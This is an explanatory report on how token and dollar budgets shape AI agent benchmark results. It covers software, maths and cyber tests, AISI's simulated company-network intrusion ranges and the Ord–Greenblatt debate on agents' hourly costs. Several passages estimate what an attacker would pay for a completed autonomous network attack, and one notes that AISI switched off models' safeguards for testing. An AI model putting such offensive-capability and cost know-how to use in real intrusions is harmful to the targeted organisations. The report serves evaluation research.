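The score y is in percentage points, and cap is the token limit. Growth is weak if g is below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as still rising if the last doubling of the token limit added just over 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five runs per task, that takes only two more successes in 500 runs. On FrontierMath, which has 60 runs per model and condition, it takes only one.

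The test is most convincing on benchmarks where all the models showed the same pattern. All six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the hacking challenges were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier and the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off before 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro shows no clear pattern, which is unsurprising because its average growth is almost exactly at the threshold.

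Some of the flat curves may come from the rules for ending a run. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, 92% of runs ended because the agent kept repeating its answer, and 8% used up their 30 million tokens. A larger budget would not have changed the 92%. A scaffold that pushed the agent to start afresh might have changed them, but McFadyen and colleagues tried only one scaffold and present their results as a lower bound. The budget mattered more on TerminalBench, where about a third of the runs without feedback ran out of tokens.

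### Reach, reliability and efficiency

Newer models had higher curves on nearly every benchmark. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues measured reach, reliability and efficiency separately. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs, so a single lucky success did not count. They measured reliability (the share of successful runs) and efficiency (the output tokens per solution) only on tasks within reach.

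They then estimated how each quantity changed with a model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table shows the change their estimates imply between the oldest model and the newest, which were released about a year apart.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
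| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. Efficiency improved less consistently, but the savings were large where they occurred. A model that needs a quarter as many output tokens on hacking challenges makes the same break-in much cheaper, even if token prices stay the same. The comparison might be unfair because newer models also solve harder tasks, so they repeated it on the tasks that every model could solve. The saving in output tokens was then 60% on hacking challenges and 39% on TerminalBench. The saving in dollars could be quite different, since these figures exclude the text that agents read.

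The definitions also don't fully separate reach from reliability. If an old model solves a hacking challenge in one run out of ten, it has only an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs, so the challenge will nearly always count as out of reach. But a user with a good checker could solve it 90% of the time by running the same model 22 times. When a newer model solves the challenge in most runs, the study records a gain in reach, although the old model could already solve it at a higher price.

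The estimates also depend on only a few models (six from two companies on most benchmarks). They are averages over tasks, and AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Submitting more than once

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks. Between the first submission and the best one, the average score rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the gain came within three or four submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but took 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, it took five submissions with feedback and 14 without.

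Oracle feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. The large effect on Humanity's Last Exam is the least useful in practice, because people who ask a model an expert-level question can seldom tell it that its answer is wrong, whereas software often comes with tests.

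Even for runs without feedback, the scoring assumes a perfect checker, because a run succeeds if *any* of its submissions is right, whether or not the agent knows which one. The score therefore measures coverage across the attempts within a single run. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored these runs by their first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro was an exception, because agents that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, having a language model pick one of the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

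The fall was largest on HealthBench, where agents appeared to reach a good answer and then spoil it. Noisy marking could produce the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, marked the answers, and McFadyen and colleagues checked a sample of its marks against two stronger models. Where the stronger models roughly agreed, GPT-4o-mini's marks differed from theirs with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where full marks are 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions. That is true of an average, but a rule that keeps the best of several marks favours marks that are too high by chance.

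For these comparisons, an answer on HealthBench counted as a success if its mark reached about 0.38. If the grading errors follow a bell curve, an answer that deserves 0.30 would reach that mark about one time in three. The errors were concentrated on certain questions, which limits the effect, but the measured gains from repeated submissions on HealthBench are probably still too high. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem. In the sample, GPT-4o-mini accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, though it rejected 12% of the right ones.

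### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator can also split the same token budget between several runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the whole budget with ten independent runs using a tenth each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The table gives average scores at the full budget and the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Ten runs do better from |
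|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the token budget across several runs helps once each run gets only about 22,000 tokens. A fresh start can lead to a different line of thought, and little is lost by abandoning the old one. Each run needs between half a million and a million tokens on TerminalBench, and between 2 and 3 million on SWE-Bench Pro, because an agent has to explore the system before it can change anything, and every new run repeats that exploration.

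Dong and Shigida's result from programming contests therefore doesn't carry over well to tasks that require exploration. On those tasks, splitting the budget across several runs did slightly better than one long run at the top of the tested range, but worse at most smaller budgets. Splitting does save time, since ten parallel runs can finish in about a tenth of the time of one long run.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the token budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. This evidence is thin, because the average difference of 2.8 points amounts to two of 72 combinations of model and problem. But Opus 4.6 also did worse with ten runs on TerminalBench, which has far more tasks. Newer models may need fresh starts less because they are better at noticing and correcting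 their own mistakes.

### Budgets of billions of tokens

AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. By that estimate, even 30 million tokens would be far too few for a large software project. The research group Epoch AI built *MirrorCode*, a benchmark for such projects, with METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. On its public leaderboard, each run may use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days.

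In MirrorCode, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program to check its work as it goes. To succeed, its version must give exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which the agent never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes that a software engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 a task, and a $10 limit would have stopped this run at 4% of its final cost.

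Even with a large budget, every model failed the benchmark's most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, which reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56%. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Clark (2026) quotes the benchmark's developers as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs.

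The originals are open-source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation can't explain all of the successes. The $251 and $2,600 figures are prices of single runs, so they show that a $10 limit hides some abilities, but not how the success rate rises between $10 and $2,600.

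OpenAI has measured how success varies with spending on a single math problem that was open for nearly 80 years. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its internal models disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. After outside mathematicians checked the proof, OpenAI tested and published how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power.

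Persistence may have been a large part of the model's advantage. According to Scientific American, mathematicians had put more effort into proving the conjecture than into refuting it, and few would have followed such a long and tedious route without some sign that it would work. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who contributed to a companion paper on the proof, told the magazine that AI systems "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters".

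OpenAI's test covers a problem that the company already knew its model could solve. The model had worked on a collection of Erdős's problems, and a failure on one of the others could mean that it had no chance of solving it or that it needed more attempts. More attempts would also produce more wrong proofs, and mathematicians have to spend time finding the errors unless the proofs are in a formal language such as Lean.

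## Cyber tasks: results that appear only at tens of millions of tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, was its first report that ordinary token budgets were too small. Until late 2025, larger budgets had rarely changed the results of hacking tests, because agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. For the study, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. Both summarised the older parts of a run's history to keep long runs going.

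The older models gained much less from the large budgets, while the newer ones were still improving near the limit. Both groups ran in the same type of scaffold, so the difference probably comes from the models, although AISI could not precisely separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. This figure is rough because each task had only a few runs, and a task solved late in one run might have been solved early in another.

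Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens, while the last takes 25 million.

Individual runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular paid under $1 a run for easier challenges, up to $20 for most of the hard ones and nearly $100 for a few. The total cost grows because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several runs of each. Five runs at each of the 71 challenges in AISI's later test would cost about $3,550 per model at $10 a run.

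Irregular proposed judging such tasks by cost per success, and the two organisations calculated it at a range of token caps on their harder challenges. As the cap rose, cost per success first fell, because very small budgets produce almost no successes, and later rose, because the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong. The cap with the lowest cost per success is best for someone who plans to keep retrying, but it can be far below the budget needed to show what a model can do.

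In AISI's example, the success rate is 5% with a cap of 2 million tokens and 30% with a cap of 50 million. Suppose that every run stops at its first success, and that the additional successes are spread evenly across each doubling of tokens between the two caps. One success then takes about 40 million tokens with the smaller cap and about 130 million with the larger one. The smaller cap uses about a third as many tokens per success, but if the model cannot solve a task within 2 million tokens, repeating runs at that cap will never produce a success.

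### Simulated company networks

A hacking challenge usually tests one skill, but a real attack involves many steps in a row. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which an agent must complete 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network is an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

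AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, gave each run up to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that month, completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Claude Opus 4.6 was next, averaging 16 steps. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens. In July, AISI added that no model had completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a 10-million limit would have recorded no completions.

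Few runs support the high-token end of these curves. For three of the older models, AISI made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but continued only five of them to 100 million, so an average can shift beyond 10 million simply because most of the runs drop out. The completion rates are also uncertain, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three.

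McFadyen and colleagues applied their plateau test to five models on this range and found three still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the later version of Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it already completed most of the steps and had little room to improve. They also cite Folkerts and colleagues, who introduced the range, as observing that differences between leading models often become clearer at high budgets.

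In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 (which anyone can download and run) kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The two would have scored about the same in a test with a small budget. The curve doesn't show why GLM-5.2 stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to sustain such a long task.

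AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, covers a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

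Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours. With a cap of 50 million tokens, the model would therefore have failed at least half of its attempts instead of none.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, nobody responded to the intrusion, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

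### What these budgets cost in dollars

On AISI's ranges, a run's cost is only loosely related to the number of tokens it uses. The table gives the cost per token. The first three rows are for a 100-million-token run on a range such as The Last Ones, at July 2026 prices. The last row is for the median run on Zero Energy.

| Model | Tokens | Cost of run | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
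| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 100 million | $85 | $0.85 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 million | $46 | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 100 million | $1.19 | $0.01 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 73.1 million | $168 | $2.30 |

The cost figures for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are estimates based on their developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran both models through other providers. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro. But V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, and more attempts help little if the model can't get past a certain step. For tasks within its ability, V4-Pro is much cheaper. On the challenges that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

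In the spring, Breunig (2026) gave a much higher figure in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, which put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt by Mythos Preview at $12,500. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that this is an upper bound, because it prices every token at the output rate of $125 per million, while input tokens cost $25 per million.

A more realistic estimate would allow for caching. Suppose Anthropic discounted cached input by the same percentage as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, and the run had the same mix of tokens as the invented 100-step run in the first section, where nearly all of them were re-read history. The attempt would then cost about $370. With three successes in ten attempts, a completed attack would cost about $1,200, or somewhat less because successful runs stop early.

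Costs also change quickly from one model to the next. Help Net Security reports a median of $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. Its successor did the same job for 61% less and in just over a third of the time. The successor's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget.

### How a cap changes the measured trend

AISI uses its hacking challenges to estimate how fast models' time horizons grow. To find a model's horizon, an evaluator fits a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In its usual logistic form, the curve is

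P(success) = 1 / (1 + (h/h₅₀)^b)

where h is the time an expert needs, h₅₀ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of h at which P is 0.8, which works out as h₅₀ / 4^(1/b).

AISI measured these horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. AISI notes that the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than the trend predicted.

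In July, AISI compared horizons at this cap with horizons at 50 million tokens. The larger cap raised one recent model's estimated horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the best models' from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months under the small cap, a trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months, and they would grow seventeenfold in a year instead of sixfold.

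The reason is that longer tasks take more tokens. AISI looked at 78 of its own challenges and 211 software tasks from METR, and found the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each one. This number rose with the time a person would need, approximately as a power law:

tokens = c · h^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

An agent capped at B tokens therefore can't finish tasks longer than (B/c)^(1/α), however skilled it is. Suppose that each hour of human work takes the agent a million tokens, so that α is 1. A cap of 2.5 million tokens then rules out tasks longer than 2.5 hours. Suppose also that an old model has the skill for one-hour tasks and a new one for ten-hour tasks. Under a cap of 50 million tokens, their measured horizons are 1 and 10 hours, but under the 2.5 million cap they are 1 and 2.5 hours, which hides most of the improvement.

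Actual horizons respond less strongly than this. If tokens were the only obstacle, a cap 20 times as large would make the horizon 20 times as long with α at 1, and about 70 times as long with α at 0.7. In AISI's figures, horizons grow by factors of only six and seven. Agents evidently fail many of the longer tasks for lack of skill or reliability, which more tokens don't fix. The two increases are also too similar to account for a trend 60% steeper. The best models' horizon is 3 times the other model's under the small cap and 3.5 times under the large one, so the gap measured in doublings grows by only about 14%. The numbers are rounded, but most of the steepening seems to come from older models, which gain less from a large budget.

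The power law is uncertain. It covers only tasks that some agent solved within its budget, so it leaves out the solutions that would have used the most tokens. These are probably most common among the longest tasks, so the true exponent could be higher. AISI's rule of thumb, that a one-hour task takes millions of tokens and a one-week task takes billions, implies a much steeper rise than its own fit. From one hour to a 40-hour week, the rule multiplies the tokens by about a thousand, while the fitted exponents multiply them by 13 to 40. The Last Ones is closer to the fit, since its 20 hours of human work took at least 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour.

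### Why AISI keeps a low cap

A small cap may understate what models can do, but AISI explains that without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. In the formula above, when a model hardly ever fails, even on the longest tasks, almost any large value of h₅₀ fits the data. Under a small cap, the best models still fail often enough to compare with one another, and the results stay comparable with those for earlier models.

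The 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens has the same weakness. When AISI described the suite in May, its longest task took an expert 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond the longest task. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

Even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, long tasks no longer distinguish the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt under the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. These results are hard to reconcile with a horizon of about 2 hours at that cap, unless the models failed many shorter tasks. They also show that 2.5 million tokens can be enough for work that takes an expert eight hours, so the number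 of tokens needed depends heavily on the model and the task.

A low token cap is reasonable for tracking progress over time, as long as nobody reads the result as the most a model can do. A government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could achieve needs the high-budget result, even if it is less precise. For that purpose, harder tasks, which AISI has been building, would help more than lower caps.

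### Attack and defence at a few dollars a task

AISI's cyber results all come from offensive tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared offence with defence in the same scaffold. The offensive tasks were the 39 hacking challenges of Cybench, taken from security competitions. The defensive tasks came from Boss of the SOC, a public contest in which players investigate a past attack. An agent had to answer 31 questions about two incidents at a fictional company by searching the company's logs, and could pay for some outside lookups. Each agent tried every task three times. Most runs had a limit of $2.10 per task, which the agents didn't know about.

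Kassianik and colleagues then replayed the runs and counted only successes that cost $0.80 or less. The table shows scores under that limit and for the full runs, with 95% intervals for the gain in percentage points.

| Model | Offence | Gain | Defence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3% → 93.9% | 2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0% → 73.0% | 0.0 |
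| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 74.1% → 81.0% | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% → 43.9% | 0.0 | 73.8% → 77.8% | 4.0 (0.0 to 9.6) |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that spending more helps on offence but much less on defence. Only the first two rows fit that pattern. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence because it had already solved nearly all the hacking challenges for less than $0.80. V4 Pro's zero on offence is uninformative because its runs there were capped at $0.75.

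Even where spending helped, the extra successes were expensive. V4 Flash succeeded in 89 of its 117 attempts at Cybench under the $0.80 limit, at 34 cents per success. Raising the limit to $2.10 added 12 successes at about $1.50 each.

There is better evidence that the best *defensive* agent is not necessarily the one that spends the most. Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 93.9%, and spent $28.80 on the whole set with 603 tool calls. GPT-5.5 spent $56.42 and made 1,481 calls for 81.0%, and V4 Pro spent $71.82 and made 3,363 calls for 77.8%. These figures compare different models, so they don't show how any one model would do with more money. To test that, Kassianik and colleagues reran V4 Flash with the spending limit doubled to $4.20. Its score rose by 0.9 points, with an interval from −4.9 to +6.9, which is compatible with no effect or a moderate one. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped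 14 of the 93 attempts in the second run, and a larger budget could not have helped those.

An agent attacking a practice system can see when an attempt fails and try again, but one investigating logs may overlook the important field and keep searching without any sign of the mistake. Kassianik and colleagues found that extra spending often went on such searches. AISI likewise suspects that more computing power helps most where agents can check their own work. But defenders also look for weaknesses in their own software and test repairs, which gives them the same kind of feedback as attackers, and a contest about reading old logs is weak evidence about that part of their job.

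Memorization may also have flattened the defensive curves. The contest's data and answers have been public since 2017. When Kassianik and colleagues gave the models only the questions, with no logs or tools, GPT-5.5 still scored 54.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 50.0%. Recalling an answer costs almost nothing, so memorization raises scores at low spending and leaves less room for further spending to improve them.

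Refusals caused some of the flat curves on the offensive tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at Cybench and so scored zero, as it would have at any budget. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. After the researchers' account passed OpenAI's identity checks, Sol scored 87.2% in a new set of runs. Its defensive score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% over the same period, so the checks may not have been the only change. In its first set of runs, Sol had the lowest cost per success of any model on Cybench, about 14 cents, because a refusal uses hardly any tokens.

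## The dispute over whether AI agents are getting dearer per hour of work

METR's graph of time horizons shows that the length of task AI agents can complete has grown exponentially for years, but it leaves out what the agents cost to run. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that this omission could make the trend misleading. Over seven years, he writes, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency also improved a great deal, so these figures alone don't show whether the work has become more expensive. The question matters because a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but every task adds its own inference cost. Ord argues in a companion essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that spending on inference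 now drives most of the progress.

He proposes to track an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. The hours are the time a person would need, so an agent that spends $10 on a two-hour task costs $5 an hour even if it finishes in ten minutes. If the horizon and the cost of a task at that horizon both triple, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, agents become more expensive relative to people even as they improve.

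### Ord's reading of METR's chart

Ord first asked METR how much it had spent testing each model, but METR explained that the totals wouldn't answer his question. METR tries to measure the best a model can do, so it keeps spending until the results level off, and sometimes far beyond that point. Ord instead used a chart published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots several models' time horizons against dollars spent per task, with both axes logarithmic. The line for human engineers is nearly straight because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves climb steeply at first and then flatten.

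If H(x) is the horizon that a model reaches with x dollars, its hourly cost is x/H(x). On logarithmic axes, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Ord marks two points on every curve, the sweet spot and the saturation point. The hourly cost is lowest at the sweet spot, where the curve has a slope of 1, so 1% more money makes the horizon 1% longer. At the saturation point, the slope has dropped to 0.1, so 10% more money makes the horizon only 1% longer. Ord admits that the figure of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary. Marginal returns start to fall before the sweet spot, and by that point they have dropped to the level of the average return, so Ord's description of the sweet spot as the point where they start to diminish isn't quite right.

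The table gives Ord's hourly rates. The last column multiplies them by the length of the task where he states it.

| Agent | Point on the curve | Hourly rate | Spending per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | any length | $120 | $120 per hour |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | start of the plateau | $13 | |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | about $10 |
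| GPT-5 | two-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 | |
| o3 | full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

Hourly rates rise sharply along each curve. Extending GPT-5's horizon from 45 minutes to two hours takes about 25 times as much money. The extra hour and a quarter costs about $230, or $184 an hour, which is 1.5 times an engineer's wage. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents, notes that someone who can also hire people should stop spending on an agent once an extra dollar spent on it returns no more than a dollar spent on human labour. On Ord's figures, a buyer of GPT-5's work would stop well before two hours.

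Ord then found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per task and per hour, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. He calls the correlation at the sweet spots weak but clear, and concludes that moderate evidence shows hourly costs are rising exponentially and some models now cost nearly as much as people. If that continues, practical use will fall further behind METR's trend, because models will be too expensive when they first reach a given horizon.

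Ord himself lists several weaknesses in his analysis. The chart covers only a few models, and some of them submit their answer only at the last moment, so their curves jump late. The prices for OpenAI's reasoning models also looked suspiciously high, and METR's page suggested that they were estimates based on an older model, o1. Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower. At a quarter of the stated price, o3 would cost about $88 an hour instead of $350, which is less than the engineer's wage.

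Ord's most important omission is a plot of hourly cost against release date, and his figures don't show a steady rise over time. GPT-5 came out about four months after o3 and has a longer horizon, but its best hourly rate is at most $13, compared with $40 for o3. Grok 4 came out a year after the first version of Sonnet 3.5 and has the same best rate of 40 cents. A correlation between hourly cost and horizon across a handful of models from different companies may mostly reflect which companies charge more.

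The choice of models still matters in newer tests. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long tasks in AI research and took the best of three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average cost of $89.90 per run, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. Charting only the highest-scoring model would make the frontier look more than five times as expensive as charting GPT-5.5, which scored 0.018 lower.

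### Larger tasks and inference scaling

An agent's bill can grow because it takes on longer tasks or because it spends more on tasks of the same length. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates the two in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). He uses the cost ratio, which is the agent's spending as a share of what a person would cost on the same task. If an engineer charges $120 an hour, an agent that spends $12 on a task that would take the engineer two hours has a cost ratio of 5%. Dividing Ord's hourly rate by the engineer's wage gives the same ratio, so his figures for o3 correspond to 33% at the sweet spot and 292% at the full horizon.

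Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from a higher cost ratio, which is the agent's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. Many people use the term for any increase in the computing power a model uses on a task. Gains from a higher ratio run out, because an agent whose ratio has reached 100% costs as much as a person. If the ratio stays constant while tasks get longer, the agent keeps the same price advantage even as its total cost rises.

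In this invented example, two possible successors to the same model both raise the headline horizon from one hour to four.

| | Horizon at a cost ratio of 5% | Headline horizon | Cost ratio at the headline horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 minutes, for $3 | 1 hour, for $60 | 50% |
| Successor that does larger tasks | 2 hours, for $12 | 4 hours, for $240 | 50% |
| Successor that relies on inference scaling | 30 minutes, for $3 | 4 hours, for $480 | 100% |

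The two successors have the same METR-style headline horizon, shown in the middle column, but different horizons at a cost ratio of 5%. The latter is an affordable horizon, meaning the length of the longest task that a model completes half the time while its spending stays below a fixed share of human cost. The affordable horizon grows fourfold with the first successor, just like the headline horizon, but doesn't grow at all with the second. The second successor's whole improvement is available only to someone willing to pay as much as an engineer would charge.

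Greenblatt expects the cost of using models on short tasks to grow much as it does for people, with a task twice as long costing about twice as much. Beyond some length, he expects each further increase in the horizon to take a disproportionate increase in spending. He thinks better models mainly extend the proportional range to longer tasks and also become a little cheaper, and he suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. One likely exception is the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the key advances were probably ways to make good use of much more computing power relative to human cost. His view of 2025 is a judgement, since his charts use made-up data to illustrate the idea.

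*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gives some indirect support. In one group of 30 tasks, agents have to work out how a piece of scientific or engineering software behaves and rebuild it. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of these tasks, taking a median of 37 steps on those it solved, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 18, with a median of 67 steps. A newer model can therefore solve more tasks with fewer steps per task. But step counts don't measure cost, and Astra could still be the more expensive of the two.

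### Ord's answer

Ord replied the day Greenblatt's essay appeared. He accepted that some spending growth is harmless and some is a problem, but doubted that Greenblatt had found the right way to tell them apart. He suggested the sweet spot as a possible dividing line, without claiming that it matched Greenblatt's distinction.

He also pointed out that the early part of the curves in METR's chart is even more favourable than Greenblatt had assumed. Read by eye, some curves have a slope of 5 or more there, so doubling the spending would make the horizon at least 32 times as long. This strengthens the case for treating the early part separately.

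Two of Ord's other points count against Greenblatt's picture. First, extra reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers during training, doesn't always make a model better at every budget. In a later METR chart that shows tokens instead of dollars, the curves of most OpenAI models cross, and o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5 on small budgets. Second, even when a newer model is better at every budget, its sweet spot and saturation point can be more expensive, both per task and per hour.

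If a new model reaches at least as long a horizon H(x) as the old one for every amount of money x, then its hourly rate x/H(x) is no higher at any x. Its rate at the sweet spot, where x/H(x) is lowest, therefore can't be higher either. The hourly rate at the saturation point can still rise, because the new model may keep improving at spending levels where further progress is expensive, but users don't have to spend that much.

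A newer model can therefore have a higher best hourly rate only if the older model is better at some budgets. Someone whose work suits those budgets can keep using the older model as long as it is still sold at the same price. Rising hourly costs among the newest models would mean that the longest tasks are expensive at first, but short tasks need not become more expensive for anyone. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the related objection that Ord considered only models that were state of the art at release and so left out how quickly the same work gets cheaper.

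### A spending limit is not the price of a task

The most serious problem with Ord's rates is that the amounts in METR's chart are limits on spending, and an agent often finishes a task for much less. Greenblatt pointed out in the same exchange that the curves show what happens if an evaluator cuts the agent off early. METR describes this method in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025. To find the horizon at a given number of tokens, METR counts every run that hasn't finished within that number as a failure.

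Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks that take a human half an hour, 50% of those that take two hours and 20% of those that take eight hours, and each success costs $1 per hour of human work. The model's 50% time horizon is two hours, and a successful two-hour task costs $2.

With a limit of $7 per run, results on the shorter tasks don't change, but every success on an eight-hour task costs $8 and now counts as a failure. If there are equal numbers of tasks of each length, the logistic curve that evaluators fit to the results gives a horizon of only about 1.5 hours. The chart would show that the model needs $8 to reach two hours. Dividing $8 by two hours gives $4 an hour, although successful two-hour tasks cost $1 an hour.

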